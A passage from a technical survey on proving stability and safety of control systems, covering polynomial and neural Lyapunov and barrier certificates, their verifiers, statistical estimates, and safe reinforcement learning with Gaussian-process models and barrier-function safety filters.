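which converges to 0 from everywhere, as V = ln(1 + x^2) + y^2 proves. No polynomial can prove it. Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), shows this by comparing V at two points on a trajectory. From (k, k), the state passes through (e^(k-1), 1) on its way to 0. For k = 10, it goes from (10, 10) to about (8100, 1). At the start, a polynomial V grows only like a power of k, but at the later point it grows exponentially, so for large k it must have risen. (If V happens not to depend on x when y = 1, the same argument works with another value of y.)

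This need not matter for a bounded region. In the same system, V = x^2 + y^2 decreases wherever y < 1, except at the origin, so it certifies the disc of radius 1. But *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) gives a system of degree seven that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the equilibrium.

Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that every stable homogeneous system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system that they discovered using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro. They also provide a computer-checked proof. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, the system is

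dr/dt = r^3(-1 + 5 cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r^2.

As the state circles the origin, its distance r from the origin can grow 34-fold within a half-turn, but it shrinks by a factor of 23 over each complete half-turn. In the function V = r^2 e^(-5 sin 2θ), the exponential factor offsets the temporary growth in r, so V always decreases.

No polynomial works as a Lyapunov function for this system. If P is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N, let g be the rate at which ln P changes with the angle θ on the unit circle, divided by 2N. For P never to rise along a trajectory, w = 1 - 5 cos 2θ - g must be nonnegative. The average of w is 1, so its second Fourier coefficient, which measures variation at the frequency of cos 2θ, has size at most 1. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the same coefficient of g has size below 1 for every degree. The sum of the two coefficients must have size 5/2 to match the term 5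 cos 2θ, but these bounds keep it below 2. An SOS search on this system would therefore fail at every degree. A ratio of two polynomials works as a Lyapunov function here, so a search over ratios could succeed.

Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems, and so is deciding whether a quadratic Lyapunov function exists or whether the unit ball is invariant. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, with or without Lyapunov functions, can solve all such problems in time polynomial in their size. This result concerns the hardest cases as the number of variables grows, so many particular systems remain easy. Vladimir Arnold asked in the 1970s whether any algorithm can decide stability for all polynomial systems, and the question was still open in July 2026.

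### When rounding makes a certificate false

Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers and accept small constraint violations. In the worked example with V = x^2, suppose a solver with a tolerance of one millionth returns γ = 1.0000001 and a = 2. The entry 2 - aγ is -0.0000002, which the solver treats as zero. The resulting claim that the set V ≤ γ lies in the basin of attraction of 0 is false, because the set contains the equilibria at 1 and -1.

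Stepping back from the optimum and checking the result in exact arithmetic solves this problem. With γ = 0.99 and a = 2.01, the two entries of Q are exactly 0.0101 and 0.01, both positive. For a larger matrix, one rounds the entries of Q to fractions and adjusts them until z^T Qz equals the polynomial exactly. An exact factorisation then shows whether Q is positive definite. This check succeeds if the adjustment is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Because V and dV/dt are zero at the equilibrium, z must leave out the constant monomial. Otherwise, Q would have a zero eigenvalue that rounding could make negative.

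Numerical problems can also stop a search too early. Iannelli and colleagues report that solvers often return "infeasible" for a step while the certified region is still much smaller than the basin. Their hybrid method switches to a different iteration when this happens.

### Statistical estimates

Simulation avoids most of these difficulties but gives a weaker guarantee. If N randomly chosen starts all converge, then with 99% confidence the fraction of all possible starts that fail to converge is below about 4.6/N. For two million starts, this bound is 2.3 in a million. A small set of starts that fail to converge may remain, and a disturbance could push the system into it.

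*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) instead estimates the largest value of dV/dt on a level set of a given V. The goal is to show that this maximum is negative, excluding a small region around the equilibrium that needs a separate proof. Many randomised searches climb towards high values of dV/dt. The method divides the results into blocks, keeps the highest value in each, and fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the maxima of large samples. The distribution's finite upper endpoint serves as an estimate of the true maximum. The method accepts the level set if an upper confidence bound on this endpoint is below zero.

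The theory assumes that the searches have run long enough to sample from their long-run distribution, that the blocks are large, and that dV/dt has a regularly shaped peak. If these assumptions hold, 99% confidence means that the method would wrongly accept a bad level set in at most about one run in a hundred, not that 99% of trajectories converge. Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate because a finite set of runs cannot show that the searches found every important peak. Their goodness-of-fit test cannot show this either.

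On the planar system whose basin ends at a closed loop, SOS programming certified 95% of the basin, while the statistical method accepted 83% with the same V and 37% with a simpler V of its own. With a ten-minute limit, SOS programming handled up to 20 dimensions and the statistical method up to 500. However, this second test used a linear system, whose stability could have been proved outright by solving the matrix equation for P. The result shows that the sampling can run in 500 dimensions, but not that it finds the worst state of a nonlinear system that large.

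## How can a neural network controller or certificate be verified?

Sum-of-squares programming requires polynomials, and a neural network controller is not a polynomial. A network alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear functions, usually tanh or ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many researchers also use a network for the certificate V or h, which can then take shapes that a low-degree polynomial can't. One training run can fit the controller and the certificate together. A very small network is enough for the worked example, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) equals |x|, which falls along every trajectory in the basin. When a network has thousands of trained weights, however, nobody can tell by inspection where the inequalities hold.

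### The learn-and-check loop

The usual procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the networks on sample states, with a loss that adds up the amounts by which V violates its inequalities there.
2. Have a verifier look for a violation anywhere in the region.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the samples and train again. If it proves that there is none, stop.

A loss of zero means only that the inequalities hold at the samples. In the worked example, with V = x^2 and samples at ±0.05, ±0.15 and so on up to ±0.95, V falls at every sample, so the loss is zero. But if the region of interest is |x| ≤ 1.04, V does not fall everywhere in it, and trajectories that start above 1 diverge.

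Successful simulations are not a proof either. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller and a function V to balance a pole on a moving cart, a system with four states. After the first of two training stages, all the simulated trajectories converged, but in every run V still violated its inequality somewhere.

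Full verification is slow, so most loops first run a quick search that starts from random states and follows the gradient towards larger violations. This works well early in training, when violations are common, but later they can be very hard to find. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) trained a V for a two-jointed robot arm with a neural controller. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, took 2.6 seconds to find a violation in an early candidate and 53 minutes to find one in a late candidate that was almost correct.

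Once the proof succeeds, the theorems apply to V regardless of how it was trained, just as they would to a function found by hand. In both cases, a common mistake is to treat the whole checked region as certified, when only a sublevel set of V that fits inside it is certified.

### How the verifiers work

The solver dReal looks for a state that violates the inequality. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes how it does this with interval arithmetic. In the worked example with V = x^2/2, dV/dt = -x^2 + x^4. For x between 0.5 and 0.9, the first term is at most -0.25 and the second at most 0.656, so the upper bound is 0.406, which doesn't show that dV/dt is negative. The bound is loose because it adds the first term's value at x = 0.5 to the second's at x = 0.9. Cutting the interval at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 gives four pieces, each with a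 negative upper bound, which proves that dV/dt is negative on the whole interval.

dReal can handle sines, exponentials and tanh, but only on a bounded region, and large networks need a huge number of pieces. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, timed it on an inverted pendulum. With a two-layer V, the check that V decreases took about 989 seconds when it finished, and half the trials ran past an hour. With three layers, every trial did.

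Mixed-integer programming suits ReLU networks, because each ReLU is either on or off. If a neuron's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and describes the output y by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z - l(1 - a).

These inequalities force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0, so they describe the neuron exactly. A solver then maximises the change in V over a cell of the region. If the maximum is negative, V is proven to decrease throughout that cell. Nonlinear dynamics must first be enclosed between linear bounds. In the worst case, each neuron that could be either active or inactive within the cell doubles the solver's work.

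α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation, which encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. If z lies between -1 and 3, for example, ReLU(z) lies below the line 0.75(z + 1) and above the line αz for any α from 0 to 1. Passing such lines through all the layers gives linear bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region or fixes a neuron as on or off, and tries again on each part. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that ordinary bound propagation can't make use of a fixed neuron, so the method adds multipliers β that carry this information. The parts are independent, so a GPU can process many at once.

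In continuous time, the verifier must also bound ∇V · f, the product of the network's gradient and the dynamics. Li and colleagues added tighter bounds for the derivatives of tanh and a similar function to α,β-CROWN. For barrier functions, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds each layer's derivative matrix and multiplies the bounds together. A control barrier function only requires that some available input satisfy the barrier condition. If each input can take any value between -U and U, the best choice adds U|∇h · g_i| to dh/dt for each input i, where g_i is the matching column of g. Substituting these terms leaves an inequality in x alone, so the verifier doesn't have to search over inputs.

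Linear bounds on a product are loose, and tightening them means splitting the region into pieces, whose number grows quickly with dimension. Suppose a proof needs bounds accurate to 0.001 on a four-dimensional box of side 1. If the error is about as large as the width w of a piece, the proof takes about 10^12 pieces. If the error is about w^2, it takes 10^6, and if it is about w^3, only 10^4. To get errors that shrink faster with w, Wei and colleagues use networks with a built-in limit on their slope, which lets them bound the second and third derivatives too. Their verifier checked the pendulum's decrease condition in 0.7 seconds.

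Yarbrough and colleagues' program, Hyperlyve, uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of its flat-sided pieces. (|x| has two, one on each side of 0.) A linear function is smallest at a corner of its piece, so Hyperlyve can prove that V is positive by checking the corners. ∇V is constant on each piece, so f is the only nonlinear part of ∇V · f. For a valid V for the robot arm, Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds on a CPU, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier ran for more than an hour on a GPU. On smaller systems, the gap was narrow or reversed. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP.

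### Near the equilibrium

Interval splitting never finishes at the equilibrium itself. In the worked example, the upper bound on dV/dt for x between 0 and b is b^4. This is positive for every b, so the piece that contains 0 always fails, however small it is. dReal stops when the pieces are smaller than a set tolerance and reports a possible violation, which may not be a real one. (If it reports that there is no violation, the tolerance doesn't weaken the result.)

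By hand, one avoids this by factoring dV/dt as -x^2(1 - x^2), which is clearly negative near 0 except at 0 itself. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, do something similar for networks. Their certificate is

V(x) = |φ(x) - φ(0)|^2 + x^T P x,

where φ is a network. They choose P to cancel the quadratic part of the network term, so that near 0 V behaves like a multiple of the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linear part. Bounds on the second derivatives then give the radius of a ball in which V must fall, and dReal checks the rest. They excluded a ball of radius 0.0001 from the dReal check. On the planar system from the first section whose basin ends at a closed loop, the verified region came close to the true basin.

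Hu and colleagues use a separate quadratic function inside the excluded ball. Their argument also needs a bound on the second derivatives of the dynamics, which they estimate from densely sampled states. Sampling can miss the maximum, so this step isn't fully proved.

Most other methods exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and prove only that the state ends up close to it. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the excluded radius is about 0.01 for one dReal-based tool and 0.0001 for another, while Hyperlyve excludes a box of half-width 0.000001. This exclusion can hide a serious mistake. Li and colleagues tested controllers released with an earlier paper and found that none kept the system at rest at its target. One, for a mass on a frictionless track, applied a force of 0.37 at the target instead of zero, so the target was not an equilibrium.

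Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. Interval arithmetic can avoid this by rounding every bound outwards. Mixed-integer solvers, like semidefinite solvers, tolerate small constraint violations, and GPU verifiers normally use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their results are proofs only if the inequality holds by a margin larger than the accumulated error, so the check should require such a margin.

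### Learning the basin with Zubov's equation

Li and colleagues train V to approximate the solution of Zubov's equation, which is below 1 exactly on the basin. The region where V is below 1 therefore serves as a running estimate of the basin. In the first stage, they draw training states from both inside and outside this estimate. They also simulate trajectories and enlarge the training box to include every state visited by those that converge. In the second stage, they use the gradient search to remove violations.

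The verifier must then prove that V falls wherever its value is between two levels c1 and c2, and that no trajectory leaves through the sides of the box. Together these imply that every trajectory from V ≤ c2 enters V ≤ c1 in finite time and stays there. If the verifier finds a violation near one of the levels, it moves that level to exclude the violation and keeps everything it has already proved.

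According to the abstract, the estimated basins have volumes 5 to 150,000 times those of earlier methods. The range in the paper's results is slightly wider. The last ratio in the table converts the one before it to a single dimension by taking the square root for systems with two states and the sixth root for systems with six.

| System | States | Best earlier volume | New volume | Ratio | Ratio per axis | Evidence |
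|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a track | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | 1.5 | Proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | 2.9 | 1.7 | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 | Proof |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | 4.3 | Proof |
| Jet aircraft in a vertical plane | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | 383 | 2.7 | Search only |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 | 6,640,000 | 149,000 | 7.3 | Search only |

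Much of the spread comes from dimension, since doubling a region along every axis multiplies its volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. The earlier methods also trained inside a fixed box. For the quadrotor, that box has a volume of about 2,700, so a certificate that filled it would have improved on the earlier result only 61-fold. The remaining factor of about 2,400 comes from letting the box grow.

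For the six-state systems, "search only" means that the gradient search found no violation, which is not a proof. The largest proven ratio is therefore 330, for a system on which the best earlier method had succeeded in only one run out of five. For the quadrotor, Li and colleagues did prove that the smaller set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant, by checking a thin shell just outside it, which took 58 hours. This result is a barrier certificate, so it doesn't show that the state converges. They also trained a controller for a quadrotor with twelve states. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, but the search often still found states where V did not decrease.

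The abstract also reports verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. The measured times give ratios from 30 to 10,000, all on two-state systems. The new verifier took 3 to 4 seconds on each of these systems, while dReal took from 2 minutes to 11 hours, so the ratios vary almost entirely because dReal's times do. On the pole and cart, dReal returned no answer and the new verifier took 21 hours.

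### Networks that satisfy some conditions by construction

A network's structure can guarantee that V is positive, leaving only the decrease to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, test several such designs. One of them, the PLNet, has the form

V(x) = |G(x) - G(0)|^2 / 2,

where G is a network built so that the distance between two outputs is always between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. It follows that V(x) lies between μ^2|x|^2/2 and ν^2|x|^2/2, so V is positive definite whatever the weights.

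Their systems move in steps of 0.05 seconds, so a state could jump across a region's boundary in a single step. To account for this, they set the certified level below the smallest value of V among the states outside the checked box that the system can reach from inside it in one step. After the first proof, they check successive rings around the box, without retraining, until one fails. The table gives the average certified areas over five runs.

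| Certificate | Pendulum, first box | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking, first box | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Quadratic x^T P x | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum. In path tracking, where a vehicle follows a circle, the plain quadratic certified more than twice as much area as the PLNet after expansion. The PLNet worked better when it was closer to a quadratic. Its sublevel sets lie between two balls whose radii differ by the factor ν/μ, so a small ratio keeps them nearly round. Of the ratios tested, from 2 to 32, the smallest gave the largest expanded areas on both systems (1,511 and 27.1, from one run each). The proofs exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so they don't establish convergence to the equilibrium.

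### When the model is slightly wrong

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) allows for errors in the dynamics of discrete-time systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe set. The certificate V must be at most β on the starting states, be greater than β on the unsafe states, and fall by at least ε at each step until the system reaches the goal.

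Suppose that the model predicts the next state f(x), but the system actually moves to a state y within δ of it. If V has Lipschitz constant L, its values at y and f(x) differ by at most Lδ. Therefore

V(x) - V(y) ≥ V(x) - V(f(x)) - Lδ ≥ ε - Lδ,

and V still falls if the nominal decrease ε exceeds Lδ. A larger decrease or a flatter V gives more robustness.

In the worked example, a time step of 0.1 gives approximately x_next = x + 0.1(-x + x^3). For V = |x|, L is 1 and the nominal decrease is 0.1(|x| - |x|^3). A disturbance of up to 0.2 moves the next state by up to 0.02, so V falls whenever |x| - |x|^3 > 0.2. This holds for |x| between 0.209 and 0.879, the same range as in continuous time.

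Wang and colleagues compare standard training with three robust methods. The first penalises a large L, the second adds Lδ to the decrease required in the loss, and the third trains on the worst next states that a gradient search can find. They test them on an inverted pendulum and a docking manoeuvre with four states. The success rates in the table are from simulations in which an adversary chooses each error.

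| Training | Pendulum, certified δ | Pendulum, success at 0.01 | Docking, certified δ | Docking, success at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% |
| Penalty on L | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% |
| Added margin Lδ | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% |
| Worst-case samples | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% |

With random errors of up to 0.05, every controller, including those with standard training, succeeded every time, so random tests would not have shown any difference between them.

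Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, produced the certified values by checking the decrease directly over all next states within δ. The formula ε/L gives much smaller values. For the pendulum with a penalty on L, the training settings give about 0.0012, one seventh of the value that Marabou certified. The theorem also assumes that V has a Lipschitz constant, but in the experiments V is fixed at -10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe set, so it jumps at the edges of these sets and has no Lipschitz constant there. If the predicted state is just outside the unsafe set, a small error can put the real one inside it, however small the network's own Lipschitz constant is. The direct check avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on L.

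Wei and colleagues handle disturbances in continuous time. As in the ultimate bound theorem, they require V to fall faster than the worst disturbance could raise it everywhere outside a small ball around the equilibrium. For an inverted pendulum with an unknown varying torque and friction, they certified 72% to 75% of the state space as forward invariant, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method.

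### How large a system can a verifier handle?

The largest of these verified systems is a ten-state model of an epidemic in a network of ten groups. Hyperlyve trained and verified a V for it in 77 seconds, while a dReal-based tool timed out on models with eight or more groups. The model is easy for its size, because it has no controller and its structure makes a Lyapunov function simple to find. The infected shares are never negative, so if the linear part of the model is stable, a suitably weighted sum of the shares is a Lyapunov function in any dimension.

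Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole checked box as certified. This is correct for the epidemic because no trajectory leaves the box. A group's infected share can't fall below 0, where nobody can recover, or rise above 1, where nobody is left to infect. They also test the system dx/dt = -x + xy, dy/dt = -y from the previous section, checking it for |x| and |y| up to 10. Some trajectories leave that box before they return, so the inequalities prove convergence only from a sublevel set inside the box.

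The largest verified system with a neural controller is an eight-state robot arm from Wei and colleagues, whose proof also allows for a bounded disturbance. Checking that V decreases took 9.5 hours on one GPU for the arm, compared with about 8 minutes for a six-state quadrotor. Halving the slope limit of V reduced the arm's time to 5.1 hours, but Wei and colleagues point out that a flatter V checked to the same absolute tolerance is checked less precisely.

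## Can safety be kept while a controller is still learning?

The proofs so far assume known dynamics or a known bound on the model's error. A reinforcement learner often has neither. This is a program that improves a controller, usually called a policy, by trying actions and favouring those that earn more reward. The learner has to try an action to find out what it does, and a bad choice can push the system out of its basin. A certificate could rule out such actions, but it depends on a model that the learner is still gathering data to build.

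### Exploring inside a certified region

One way out is to start in a small region that is known to be safe, collect data only there, and use the data to enlarge the region. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, do this for systems that move in steps, x_next = f(x, u), where f is a rough known model plus an unknown error. They learn the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements. For each state and action it gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and grows with distance from them. If the model is well calibrated, some number β gives

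|f(x, u) - μ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u)

for all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 - δ. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. Adjust the policy to improve its performance, with a penalty where V might not fall.
2. Compute the highest value that V could plausibly take after one step. If V has Lipschitz constant L, this is V(μ) + Lβσ.
3. On a grid of states, find the largest c for which this value is below V(x) throughout V ≤ c, by a margin that covers the states between grid points.
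4. Consider the states in V ≤ c and the actions that cannot plausibly take the system out of this set. Pick the pair with the most uncertain outcome, use the current policy to drive the system to that state, and try the action.
5. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

Step 3 makes V decrease under every plausible model, so the set V ≤ c lies in the true basin as long as the confidence bounds hold. An exploratory action may raise V, but the state stays in the set, and the policy can then bring it back toward the equilibrium.

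In the worked example, x_next = x + 0.1(-x + x^3 + u + d), and the data so far show only that |d| ≤ 0.3. The earlier table shows that the interval |x| ≤ 0.78 is then robustly invariant with u = 0. At x = 0.5 the learner can safely try any outward push up to about 2.9, but at x = 0.75 the limit is 0.33. If measurements reduce the bound on d to 0.1, the learner can enlarge the interval to almost 0.946.

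The theory assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that both the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz, and that the learner observes the full state. The measurement noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The unknown error must have a bounded norm in a function space defined by the Gaussian process, which roughly means that it can't vary too sharply. The engineer has to supply this bound, because finitely many measurements can't rule out a narrow spike between them. The method also needs a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that stabilises the system in some small region. Very close to the equilibrium, V is smaller than the margin in step 3, so the check can't succeed there and the method relies on the initial policy.

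Under these assumptions, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 - δ the learner never leaves the true basin. If the learner can reach every state in the certified region, then after finitely many measurements it also explores almost everything that could be certified from the same start with the same V.

They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a weak motor. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true basin, and the pendulum never fell. They found the theoretical β too conservative and used β = 2, which gives roughly 95% confidence at each state separately. With 1,000 grid points, about 50 intervals would miss the true value on average, so the theorem's joint guarantee doesn't cover this experiment.

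The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) instead bounds the possible trajectories several steps ahead and requires every plan to end in a set already known to be safe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists excessive caution, poor scaling and the need for an initial safe policy or set as bottlenecks. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), for example, assumes a linear controller that stabilises the linear part of the model. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) searches for the largest safe region and the most accurate model together, because each depends on the other.

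### A budget for violations

Lyapunov functions can also enforce a limit on expected cost, which is a weaker guarantee. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with constrained Markov decision processes. Each visit to a state x has a cost q(x) ≥ 0, and the expected total cost of a run must not exceed a budget b. Their Lyapunov function L is nonnegative, is zero where the run ends, and satisfies L(x0) ≤ b at the starting state x0 and

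q(x) + E[L(x_next)] ≤ L(x)

everywhere else. L(x) works like the budget that remains at x, from which each step pays its cost. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total cost is at most L(x0), and so at most b. Any policy that satisfies the inequality at every state therefore meets the budget, and the learner can look for improvements one state at a time.

The method starts from a policy that already meets the budget and spreads the unused budget over the run. If that policy has an expected cost of 2, the budget is 5, and runs last 30 steps on average, L can allow an extra cost of 0.1 per step.

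A bound on the average does not prevent a single violation. Suppose that each violation costs 1 and the budget is 1:

- Policy A commits one violation in every run, so its expected cost is 1.
- Policy B commits 100 violations in one run out of 100 and none in the others, so its expected cost is also 1.

Both policies meet the budget. Only a budget of zero rules out violations, but a small budget makes them rare. With b = 0.01, at most 1% of runs can contain a violation.

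Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25 × 25 grid, where an agent had to reach a destination within a budget of either one or five obstacle crossings on average. Once the algorithms had found a policy within the budget, all later policies stayed within it. A standard Lagrangian method, which adds a weighted penalty for crossings to the objective, was more likely to exceed the budget during training. The proof that every new policy meets the budget assumes exact values of L, but in the learning experiments neural networks estimated them.

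### A filter around the learner

A CBF safety filter can instead check every action the learner proposes. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines the filter with a Gaussian process that learns the model error. The filter corrects for the predicted error and keeps a margin of k standard deviations, which shrinks as data arrive.

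They state that the safe set is then forward invariant with probability 1 - δ, or that a larger set is if the filter cannot fully meet the condition. But their example, k = 2 for 95% confidence, applies to a single prediction, whereas this argument for invariance needs every prediction along the trajectory to be within its margin. For 100 independent predictions, the probability of that is only 0.6%. (The true risk is much lower than this suggests, because an error does harm only when the state is near the boundary.)

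A margin can also fail because the learner changes its behaviour. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, learned a model from one policy's data and set the margin to cover 95% of its errors. In quadrotor tasks, the margin covered as little as 3% of the errors on policies produced later in training. The original policy had taken nearly the same action every time it was in a given state, so the effect of the action couldn't be separated from that of the state. For example, if the true system is dx/dt = -x + u and the data always have u = -x, then dx/dt = -3x - u fits them perfectly, although u has the wrong sign. One of the learned quadrotor models had the wrong sign for a motor.

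Adding much larger random variations to the actions during data collection improved the model and raised the median coverage on the quadrotors to between 88% and 96%. But it also made data collection less safe, because the system was more likely to diverge.

Kushwaha and Biron then used the improved models to train policies on simulated quadrotors and a pole on a cart. They tested a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with and without the filter, and compared both versions with two methods that penalize violations. Each figure in the table is an average over five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

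| Task and measure | SAC with filter | SAC alone | SAC with penalty | SAC with Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, balancing: unsafe episodes | 0% | 32.4% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Pole, tracking: unsafe episodes | 0% | 58.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking: unsafe episodes | 0% | 39.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking: unsafe episodes | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking: steps that break any limit | 12.6% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |

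An episode counts as unsafe only if it breaks a limit that has a barrier function. In the 3D tracking task, only the minimum altitude had one, and the filtered policy broke the other limits about as often as the unfiltered one. Adding a Lagrangian cost for all the limits reduced the rate of these violations to 0% while keeping the filter's protection. When the 3D quadrotor was 5% heavier than expected, it broke its altitude limit in every episode despite the filter, even when the filter used the exact model of the normal craft, because the extra weight took up half of the available thrust range.

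The table describes policies that have finished training. During training on the 2D tracking task, the filter lowered violations to 5.7 per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for the penalty and 24.5 for the Lagrangian method. Kushwaha and Biron certify a policy and filter only after freezing them, using a statistical test on 300 new episodes. If at most 8 are unsafe, the risk per episode is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. With a suitably chosen margin, 68 of 80 filtered policies passed, but any further learning would invalidate the result.

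Guarantees that hold during training are easier to obtain when the dynamics are known and linear. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* constrains each update to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, so every intermediate controller stabilises the system when the safety filter is inactive.

### Learning to rely on the filter

A filter that corrects every dangerous action can turn many different proposals into the same executed action, so the learner observes only one outcome and cannot tell which proposal is better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies this problem, called action aliasing, both when the filter is treated as part of the environment and when it is treated as part of the policy. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, action aliasing stopped 4 of 10 training runs on the pole from learning anything. In one of these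 runs, the filter turned 55% of the action range into a single action. Adding a penalty on the size of the correction fixed all four runs, because proposals that needed less correction then received a smaller penalty.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn in *Safety Filtering While Training* that the learner may also come to depend on the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random test environments. They trained some policies with the filter, some with a reward that penalises unsafe proposals, and some with both.

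| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without a filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without any protection. The filter had prevented collisions during training, so the policy had little opportunity to learn to avoid them. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement when policies ran without a filter. With random disturbances in the motion, training with both the filter and the reward had a larger advantage over the reward alone, at 91.7% against 87.6%. But a policy that runs without a filter loses the filter's guarantee, and the best one here still failed in about 7% of environments.

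Some learning controllers counteract the filter. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a drone controller that compares the aircraft's motion with a reference model and compensates for the difference. When the filter changes a command, this also makes the motion differ from the reference. The controller then counteracts the filter's correction, and its parameters grow until they reach their limits, which can make the aircraft less stable. Including the filter's corrections in the reference model prevents this.

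### Guiding a trained agent without retraining

Offline reinforcement learning avoids dangerous exploration by training only on recorded data. Once deployed, the agent may still fail when it reaches states that the data hardly cover. In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) try to reduce this risk at test time without changing the agent's weights. Their agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It includes a learned model of the environment, so it can simulate trajectories before it acts.

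The method, called SAS, gives each state and action an energy of -log ρ, where ρ is an estimate of how often the agent visits that state and takes that action. Unfamiliar behaviour therefore has high energy. SAS then works in two rounds:

1. It generates several trajectories from the starting state, picks the one with the lowest peak energy, and gives the agent a short segment of it as a prompt.
2. It generates more trajectories with this prompt and counts the steps on which a Lyapunov-like function does not rise. This function measures how much higher the energy could still get. A segment of the trajectory with the highest count becomes the final prompt.

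Han and colleagues tested SAS on 12 simulated navigation tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. For an agent trained with cost data, SAS lowered the average cost from 1.18 to 0.90 with almost no change in reward. The number of tasks above the limit fell from nine to three, although the cost rose on three tasks. An agent trained to imitate only safe trajectories had a lower average cost, 0.60, but received less than half the reward.

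SAS makes its Lyapunov condition more likely to hold, but does not prove that it holds. It chooses the trajectory that meets the condition on the most steps, even if that trajectory violates it on others. Han and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the chosen trajectory leaves a certain set, and under suitable conditions this bound shrinks as SAS generates more trajectories. But the trajectory is imagined, and the real environment may respond differently. The prompt also influences the agent's actions without constraining them.

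The set also consists of familiar states, which are not necessarily safe. Familiar states were usually safe in the test data because the expert trajectories mostly avoided hazards. If the recorded trajectories had often passed through a hazard, SAS could have steered the agent into it.

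## Do the guarantees hold on real machines?

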